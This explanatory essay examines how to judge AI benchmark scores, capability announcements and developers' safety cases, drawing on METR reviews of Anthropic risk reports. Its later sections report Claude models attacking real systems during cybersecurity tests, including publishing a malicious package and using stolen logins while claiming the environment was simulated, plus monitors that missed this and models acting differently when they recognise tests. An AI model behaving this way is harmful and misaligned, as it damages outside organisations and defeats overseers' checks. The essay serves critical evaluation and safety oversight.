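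The argument holds only if publishing a score costs little and buyers would detect a false one. Buyers must also agree on which scores are better, know that the developer has run the test, and assume the worst about any score the developer doesn't publish.

Buyers of AI models often don't know whether a developer has run the test. Suppose half of developers haven't, and their models would average 70 if they did. A silent developer might then have no result to hide. The process stops early, with buyers assuming a score of about 66 for any silent developer, and they can't tell developers that scored 50 or 60 from those that never ran the test. Trial registration prevents this because everyone knows that a result should exist. Academics who register their plans in advance give their readers the same advantage.

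People may also be less sceptical than the theory requires. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* One player saw a secret number and chose whether to reveal it, but could not lie. The other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. Players tended to reveal high numbers and hide low ones. Guessers did not lower their guesses enough when the number was hidden, unless they had repeated feedback about their mistakes.

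Readers of release reports get little feedback of that kind. Outsiders may not rerun a benchmark until months later, and they may never run one that the developer did not mention. There is also little sign that scepticism is forcing developers to disclose more. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Its makers added new criteria and companies in 2025, so part of the fall may come from a harder test and a different group.

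How suspicious a reader should be of a missing score depends on how often developers leave out good scores. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model did badly on a benchmark, and that the developer would certainly leave out a bad score. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a missing score is bad. The percentages in the middle column are invented.

| Situation | Chance that the developer would leave out a good score | Chance that the missing score is bad |
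|---|---|---|
| The developer reported the benchmark last time and its rivals still do | 5% | 83% |
| Some rivals have dropped it | 20% | 56% |
| Most developers have moved to a harder version | 50% | 33% |
| Few developers have ever reported it | 95% | 21% |

A reader can therefore learn almost nothing from a missing score on an obscure benchmark, but a missing score on a standard benchmark that the developer used last time is a serious warning. A large customer or a journalist can also ask the developer whether it ran the test. If the developer says yes but won't give the score, readers can rule out the explanation that it never ran the test.

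## Checking whether a test supports the conclusion drawn from it

A score can be accurate and the sentence built on it still false. Suppose a model answers 95% of a set of school maths problems correctly, and its developer writes that it "reasons better than most adults". An outsider could rerun the test, get 95% again and still not know whether the sentence is true. It helps to ask three questions in order:

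1. Does the test measure the ability that the claim names?
2. Did the testers state the conditions, and do those conditions suit the claim?
3. Does the conclusion stay within what they tested?

The order saves work. If a test measures the wrong ability, better settings will only measure the wrong ability more precisely.

### Whether the test measures the ability named

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined whether 445 benchmarks support the conclusions drawn from them. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 2,189. An AI model screened out most of those, and 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each one, the experts recorded how the article defined the ability being tested, where the tasks came from, how answers were scored, and what evidence the article gave that the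 score meant what it claimed.

| Good practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it tests | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that it measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses statistical tests or error estimates to compare results | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly every article had at least one weakness. Even when articles defined what they were testing, almost half of the definitions covered something people disagree about, such as "harmlessness". Two benchmarks for "reasoning" may therefore test quite different things.

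A benchmark can also accidentally measure skills it wasn't meant to test. About a fifth of the benchmarks reviewed required answers in a particular format, so a model could know the answer and still be marked wrong for a formatting error. The choice of questions can limit the conclusions a score supports. The AIME mathematics competition bans calculators, so its examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with, and a high score is weak evidence that a model can solve problems with harder numbers.

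Bean and colleagues recommend that people who build benchmarks do eight things: define the ability they want to test, avoid measuring anything else, choose representative questions, admit the limits of reused material, prepare for leaked questions, compare models statistically, study the errors, and explain why the score is evidence of the ability. They applied these recommendations to GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems, and judged it a generally valid test of school maths. But they wanted more clarity when people use it to support claims about "logical reasoning". The developer in the opening example could safely have written that its model solves school maths problems.

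Two experts reading the same article for the review agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also covered only conference papers, so its percentages may not apply to benchmarks that companies publish themselves. Developers do quote many academic benchmarks, though, and the faults in those benchmarks affect the developers' claims too. Baack and colleagues found that "general knowledge" was the second most popular category in 2025 release announcements, but the leading tests in it mostly covered science and mathematics, so a model that leads the category may mainly be good at those subjects.

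### When the model has seen the questions

Contamination is the form of data leakage in which test questions, or close copies of them, appear in a language model's training data. It can happen without anyone cheating, because developers train on huge amounts of web text and people post benchmark questions online. Academics contribute as well. An audit of 255 studies that tested ChatGPT, cited in *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models within a year.

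A benchmark can become less informative even if no model trains on it. If many teams keep whichever methods raise their score on one test, those methods gradually become tailored to it.

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data, but usually only the developer can do that. Benchmark makers can help by putting a canary string, a unique run of characters, in their files. If a model can complete the string, its training data probably included one of those files. Outsiders can also write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall, as they did when researchers tried this with GSM8K. A held-out test, whose questions the developer has never seen, avoids contamination as long as the questions stay secret.

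A lower score on new questions doesn't by itself show that a model overfitted to the old ones, because the new questions may be harder. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, and almost all of them scored lower on the 2025 exam. The relevant check is whether extra training improved a model by a similar amount on both exams.

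| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B, before extra training | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| The same model after LIMR training | 30.7 (+10.0) | 7.8 (−0.9) |
| The same model after Oat-Zero training | 28.0 (+7.3) | 8.8 (+0.1) |
| DeepSeek R1-Distill 1.5B, before extra training | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| The same model after DeepScaleR training | 37.0 (+8.3) | 30.3 (+8.0) |

DeepScaleR's gain carried over to the newer exam, while the gains from LIMR and Oat-Zero disappeared. This suggests that those two methods had improved the model at the 2024 questions more than at mathematics in general. The results don't show whether the questions had leaked into the training data or the teams had kept whatever scored well on them. Each exam has only 30 questions, so the result for any single model is uncertain.

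### Whether the conditions suit the claim

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can get a different score each time it takes a test. Hochlehnert and colleagues gave nine small models short mathematics tests, changing one condition at a time to measure how much the scores changed.

| What they changed | Largest reported change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices | 15 |
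| Temperature, which controls how random the choices are | 15 |
| Top-p, which limits the choice to likelier words | 8 |
| Computer hardware | 8 |
| Testing software | 4.5 |

Much of this variation comes from short tests, where one extra correct answer out of 30 adds 3.3 points. Averaging over several runs reduces it. The untrained R1-Distill model's AIME 2024 score had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs, so an average of ten runs has a standard error of about 1.5. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

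Some published gains disappear when the tests are rerun this way. The OpenRS team had reported gains of 10–15% for its models on several mathematics tests. In the rerun, the three OpenRS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the model they were built from. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The models in that study were small and date from early 2025. Today's largest models may give steadier scores, but they also have more settings to choose from. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 80.8% over 25 trials at its highest thinking setting. Gringras and Salahshoor then worked through nine downgrades, including less reasoning, fewer tools and a simpler scaffold (the software that lets a model plan and act in steps), and arrived at 9.9%.

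Nobody has measured that 9.9%. Six of the nine steps are estimates based on other comparisons, and the three measured steps also switched to an older model. The example is more useful for showing how small losses multiply. If nine settings each reduce a model's remaining score by 10%, and the losses are independent, the model keeps only 0.9^9, or 39%, of its original score.

Repeated attempts can change a score even more. Suppose a model solves each task 30% of the time. If the testers run it ten times and average the results, it scores about 30%. If they count a task as solved when any of the ten attempts succeeds, it scores 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. (Real models tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks, so the actual rise would be smaller.) The higher score is fair for a programmer whose software can automatically pick out the attempt that works. The 30% score is the relevant one for a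 patient asking a medical question, who gets one answer and has no such check.

The wording of a prompt can also affect the result. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, used GPT-5.2 on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier.

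The right settings for a test depend on the claim. To find out whether a model can do something at all, including something dangerous, testers should use the strongest settings they can. To predict what customers will get, they should use the settings and budget that customers use.

### Whether the conclusion goes beyond the test

Suppose a paper finds that GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model from 2024, misreads 40% of a set of scans. Concluding that "AI cannot read scans" would go far beyond this evidence, which covers only one model and one set of scans. Gringras and Salahshoor set out to measure how common such overgeneralizations are in academic papers, and how far the tested models were behind the best available.

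The researchers searched a large database of academic papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. They then used a DeepSeek model to select 18,574 that had tested a named language model on a practical task, in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. To compare models, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the best model tested from the score of the best model publicly available at the time of the test.

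The median gap across the 12,668 papers with usable scores was 10.45 points, compared with 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median gap represents about ten months of progress. The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year because the models academics used improved only about two-thirds as fast as the best available models.

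An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew a conclusion about "AI" or language models in general, and the odds of an abstract doing so rose by about 23% a year. Readers often could not tell under what conditions a model was tested. Among papers that tested a model capable of extended reasoning, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether extended reasoning was switched on.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the researchers ran their tests, and only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. If they assumed no delay, the median gap rose to 14.84 points, and if they assumed a year, it fell to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and had a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress. That figure is better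 measured, but it may be too low for the other papers, because researchers who report their test dates may be more careful in other ways.

Some gap is also almost inevitable, because the comparison is with the best model in the world. About 17% of papers had tested that model, and hardly any could have tested a better one. The 52.5% estimate relies on 231 papers that two people labelled by hand. Using only one person's labels would change it to 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the person. The search also missed many papers, finding about 60% of the relevant ones in the two topic areas where the researchers checked.

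Their more basic warning is that distance from the best model "is not distance from truth". They did not rerun any of the studies, so nobody knows how many conclusions would change with a newer model.

### Do developers overstate and academics understate?

Developers want to show a new model at its best, so they have reason to test it at high settings and may overstate what customers will get. Academics often test older models with fewer tools, so they may understate what AI can do. The evidence supports parts of this account.

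Academics tend to test older models, which makes a conclusion that AI cannot do something less reliable than a conclusion that it can. If an older model fails a test, a newer one may already be able to pass it when the paper appears. A positive result is fairly likely to remain true, because newer models usually pass the tests that older ones passed.

Critics do not seem to have picked weak models to get failures. Gringras and Salahshoor predicted that papers with negative conclusions would have tested models further behind the best available. They found a difference of 0.29 points in the other direction, which was not clearly different from zero (95% confidence interval −0.79 to 0.20). Their labels for positive and negative conclusions were less reliable than they had planned, so this is weaker evidence than the sample of 12,660 papers suggests. Negative papers could still understate what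 AI can do, because both kinds of paper tested older models.

Academics also overstate results when they are promoting their own method. One example is the fluid-flow papers whose new methods beat a weak version of the standard one. The disappearing gains in mathematical reasoning look similar, and both universities and companies publish in that field. Whether researchers overstate or understate a result may depend less on who employs them than on whether they are testing their own work or someone else's.

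There is less evidence that developers overstate their results. When Epoch AI reran one science benchmark, it found no clear inflation in developers' scores. If developers overstate, they probably do so more through their choice of settings and their wording than through the scores themselves. Gringras and Salahshoor did not audit release reports, so there is no developer figure to compare with the 52.5%.

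Even when test conditions differ, a reader can treat an older model's failure in an academic paper as a rough minimum for what current models can do, and a developer's score at the highest settings as a rough maximum for performance in everyday use.

### Two announcements about Erdős problems

Two episodes at OpenAI show how much can depend on wording. Both concern Erdős's problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on his website and marks as open or solved.

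On October 12, 2025, OpenAI's Sebastien Bubeck posted that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" Erdős Problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke then posted about ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, next wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

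Bubeck's and Sellke's posts were accurate, though Sellke's was easy to misread. Weil's was false. *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no paper with the solution. The post soon disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised.

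GPT-5 Pro's search was still useful. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper with roughly 700 citations, any of which might have contained the answer. The model found the solution on the first try from a screenshot of the problem's web page. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney describe the work as "locating previously published solutions to 10 problems". Weil's post would have been true if he had written "previously published" instead of "previously unsolved".

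Critics sometimes got the wording wrong too. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet". This leaves out the difficult part, recognising that an old paper answered the question, sometimes by proving a more general result. Companies were also not alone in making the original mistake. On Christmas morning, Barreto announced that AI had solved Problem 333, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977.

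In the other announcement, on May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by Erdős. In 1946, Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a simple square grid gives about 2n. A cleverly scaled grid gives slightly more, n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C, but the exponent shrinks towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that this would happen with every arrangement. According to OpenAI, the model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed number above zero.

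Any fixed positive value of δ, however small, is enough to refute the conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof in which δ is about 6 × 10^−38, and a refinement by Will Sawin, one of the co-authors, raises it to 0.014.

This time the wording matched the result. Nine outside mathematicians, including Bloom, verified the argument and wrote their own version. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a computer-checked proof of 14,831 lines that assumes only two earlier theorems without proving them. OpenAI also acknowledged that number theorists already knew the main tools and that the surprise was their use in geometry.

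The conditions were also fairly clear. OpenAI described the model as general-purpose, with no special system for searching through proof strategies. Alon and colleagues add that it produced the mathematics in one go, and that people then used OpenAI's Codex tool to improve the presentation. A different setup also led to the same central idea. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), researchers ran many copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro together for 15 rounds without internet access, and the system produced a 22-page draft containing that idea, although by then the researchers knew that the conjecture was false.

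Even a correct proof supports only a limited conclusion. OpenAI had tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems, and readers can't tell from one success how often the model succeeds. That same month, according to Quanta Magazine, a Google DeepMind team gave a more informative figure, reporting that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems. OpenAI also suggested that the abilities behind its proof would be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. That may well be true, but researchers would have to test the claim in those fields.

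## Checking a claim that a model is safe

OpenAI's proof about unit distances showed what its model could do, because mathematicians could check the argument. A safety claim covers millions of future uses, so no single result can settle it. A model may also score low on a test of dangerous abilities only because the testers failed to bring out its full ability.

Much of the evidence is also private. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers might lose control of their models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

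### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent tests and the model never does anything harmful. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 1,000 clean results is (1 − p)^1000. The highest rate that fits the results at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

1. (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05
2. p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000)
3. p ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10 million uses would produce about 30,000 failures. When no test fails, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a close estimate of this upper limit.

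| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures at that rate in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. But a developer that wanted to show by testing alone that its model would fail no more than once in 10 million uses would need 30 million tests without a failure. Nobody would ask for that many tests if the failure were a rude reply, but even one failure may be too many if it gives someone useful help with a biological weapon.

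The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which matters more than the number of tests. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a batch of 1,000 runs would contain no such case 96% of the time. Yet in nine of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the Claude model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

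The two figures count slightly different things, and Anthropic's runs involved several models. AISI had also deliberately turned on internet access, while Anthropic's runs were supposed to have none. Still, one in 23,500 and one in five are so far apart that a failure rate means little without a description of the test conditions.

People who want to misuse a model will look for its weak points. Suppose one phrasing in 1,000 gets a dangerous request past the safeguards. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but someone who tries 3,000 unrelated phrasings has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

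### The steps of a safety case

Since testing alone can't rule out rare failures, developers combine tests with other reasons for thinking a model is safe. A safety case is an argument, with evidence for each part, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can be read in six steps:

1. Find the threat. What harm does the developer have in mind, who or what would cause it, and how?
2. Find the threshold. What result would have made the developer call the risk too high, and did it say so before running the test?
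3. Look at the test. Could a dangerous model pass it?
4. Look at the elicitation. Did the testers try as hard as a determined misuser would?
5. Compare the results with safeguards off and on.
6. Check the inference. Do the results show that the risk is low, or do they only fail to show that it is high?

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is an example of a detailed safety case. Anthropic divides its argument about one threat, misalignment (a model acting against its makers' intentions), into eight claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Another is that it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment throughout its behaviour that Anthropic doesn't know about. The company also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes.

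Numbering the claims helps a critic find the weak part of an argument. The "very unlikely" claim rests on four smaller ones, and the wording in two of those is only "somewhat unlikely". Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail together. Suppose three checks would each miss a hidden flaw 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time. If they all fail for the same reason, perhaps because the model can tell when someone is testing it, all three will miss it 20% of the time.

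Anthropic (2026) later found a real example of a shared failure. In one of the July incidents, Mythos 5 attacked real systems while writing in its reasoning that they were simulated. Anthropic then tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the incident because they treated the same reasoning as correct. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

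Readers also need to check whether a developer has changed its thresholds. Anthropic, for example, had changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons since its previous report. A developer may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but it could also move one that its model was about to cross. Readers can guard against this by comparing the results with both the old and new thresholds.

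### Danger tests that left the question open

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman found problems at several of these steps in reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint was that the companies seldom explained why their results indicated safety.

OpenAI gave its o3 model four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and did not say what result would have led it to a different conclusion. Google DeepMind shared results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated network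 attacks. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three, yet Anthropic said it had ruled out dangerous abilities.

Anthropic said Sonnet 3.7 scored so high on one biology benchmark that the test could no longer rule out danger. In its next report, Anthropic used the benchmark again without repeating the warning.

Stein-Perlman's most striking examples concern elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. METR's set-up added 0.30 to the older model's score, ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models. Google DeepMind allowed its model one attempt at each task in its only test of AI research ability, and first reported a score of about 0.15. When it recalculated the score with several attempts, it got about 0.72.

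Anthropic had cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. But that doesn't explain why a company looking for dangerous abilities should rely on the lower score. DeepMind's recalculation is more encouraging, because the company replaced its original number with a less reassuring one.

Stein-Perlman admitted to cherry-picking his elicitation examples, because companies had published too little for a systematic study. The examples therefore can't show how often elicitation is weak. Some readers defended the companies' conclusions, arguing that models could do well on short, self-contained tests and still be of little use on a long project. This defence is weaker now, because Claude worked on single tasks for roughly 10 to 34 hours in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

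Anthropic's reports, at least, have improved since 2025. Anthropic now sets out its reasoning claim by claim and has asked METR to criticise it. METR also ran a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside four companies, which its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) lists as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

In 2025 critics could ask why a company had treated a high score as safe, but in 2026 testers have no tasks hard enough to produce a reassuring score for some abilities. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release, the model did so well that METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the model's mistakes, such as misreading complicated instructions, and partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

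### Results with safeguards off and on

Readers can misinterpret even a well-run danger test if they don't know whether the model's safeguards were on. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argued in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should report results both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards show how much a model could help someone who gets around them or steals the model, while tests with safeguards show how hard they are to get around. In mid-2025 most companies reported only one kind of result. OpenAI reported both for its o1 model, while Anthropic reported results only for a version of Claude that rarely refused requests, and Google only for Gemini with its safeguards on.

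Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models to show why both matter. They measured knowledge with chemistry questions too mild to trigger refusals, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
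| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

A reader needs both the knowledge scores and the refusals to tell these models apart. GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge scores, but GPT-4o was far more willing to help. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused about as often as o1, which would be more useful to anyone who got past its safeguards. Developers have long since replaced all four models. The experiment was also only a rough substitute for real tests, because Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards.

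A safeguard also has to be running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. The company introduced filters against help with biological weapons in May 2025, but they did not cover the contractor chats until April 2026. Even an excellent test of the filters would not have revealed this, because finding the gap required checking where Anthropic was using them.

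### True conclusions and supported ones

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports during 2026. Each time it agreed with the company's overall conclusion but had serious doubts about the evidence or the reasoning. These judgments can both be right, because a conclusion that risk is low can be true even if the evidence for it is weak. Evidence supports that conclusion only if it would probably have looked different had the risk been high.

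METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) is the clearest example. Anthropic had claimed a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields. Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work for the tests to rule anything out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

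METR found several problems with the survey:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance. An employee who thought the chance was 1% would tick the same box as one who thought it was 45%.
- Five employees initially gave a different answer. Anthropic went back to those five to clarify what they meant, but not to the 11 whose answers were reassuring.
- After the follow-up, one of the five had still not directly answered the question. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, which counted a missing answer as a no.
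- The survey's title and introduction told employees that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether to rule out a higher risk level. The heading above the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, so it called possible pressure a minor problem. It took the coarse answers more seriously, because they could mean any probability from zero to 50%.

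The sample was also small. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all clearly answered no, up to 17% of staff could still think the answer was yes, by the same calculation as for clean tests. METR also doubted that employees can judge such questions well, given its earlier experiments on how AI affects programmers' work.

Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic reasoned that a model that could not fully automate research posed little risk of this kind. METR replied that AI progress might still speed up dangerously if AI ran every experiment and analysed every result while people only chose the direction. METR also wanted evidence for Anthropic's assumption that AI would automate AI research before it automated dangerous work in fields such as biology.

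An invented example shows how little such a survey can add. Suppose a reader already thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is very low. Suppose also that the survey had a 95% chance of producing its result if the risk is very low, and an 80% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the result should raise the reader's belief from 90% to only 91%. The risk may well be very low, but almost all the reasons for believing so come from outside the survey.

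In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) said that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the risk report alone. It agreed because of its own test results and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research.

Those months of use are good evidence for a reader in May, but Anthropic did not have them when it released the model in February. A risk report written to justify a release can't depend on what users find afterwards. Such evidence will never exist for a model the company uses only internally.

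In March, METR had also relied on evidence from public use when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but its main doubt was whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. The model might behave better when it recognises a test, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

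By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) accepted the new rating as their best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October. They relied mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

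The reviewers considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but the criticism is more credible because Anthropic let it through.

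They agree that the risk is low because models are not yet capable enough, but that conclusion gets weaker with every more capable model, even if nothing else changes. Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, has questioned a similar part of Anthropic's argument about an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic had argued that its assessment would probably have detected consistent misalignment in the model. Little depends on whether that is true when a model is too weak to do great harm, but the whole safety case for a much stronger model could depend on it.

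METR had far more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had in mid-July, but thought these models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement matters despite the shared risk rating, because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger.

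Outside assessors keep agreeing with Anthropic's ratings. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, written by a member of Anthropic's staff, describes an earlier round in which METR and a separate Anthropic team both disputed details but accepted the conclusion. However, METR thinks the models in all these cases were too limited to cause a catastrophe, so the agreement is weak evidence that Anthropic's methods would give the right answer for a dangerous model.

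*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that verification is the wrong goal for now because companies' safety claims are too general for anyone to prove or disprove. Cotra, who has taken part in METR's investigations, wants outsiders to concentrate on producing and publishing new evidence. The May review suggests that both kinds of work are useful. Anyone can check a specific claim, such as whether 16 people answered a question, but nobody can settle whether a risk is "very low" until someone says what probability that means.

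### The incident that the first search missed

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

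Anthropic had found the incidents by using AI agents to search the roughly 141,000 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to investigate, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access that its search had missed. Those runs included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

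That search is much better, but finding four known incidents is a weak test of it. A method that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. A stronger test would be to hide many invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many the method found.

Having to assemble a full set of files for someone else probably helped uncover the fourth incident, though METR did not discover it itself and Anthropic might eventually have found it anyway. A company preparing files for an outsider has to work out which files exist, whereas it can stop an internal search once it has an answer. Trial registration helped the FDA in a similar way.

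Anthropic also changed its explanation after the later investigation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger clues that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. It said it should not have relied so heavily on the model's own account.

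Anthropic built a new kind of exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in it about 80% of the time. Tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. A developer could therefore run thousands of tests of other kinds, find no problem, and miss a behaviour that appears in most runs of this one. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did the same about 30% of the time. They did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how often they would do it in a real one.

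### Reasons to play danger down, or up

A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to play down its risks, because a finding of high risk could delay the launch, require expensive safeguards or encourage regulation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces one critic's list of complaints about the company. One of them concerns a letter to Congress in which Anthropic attributed the break-ins to the configuration mistake and denied that they were evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from that position, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it could have handled the matter better.

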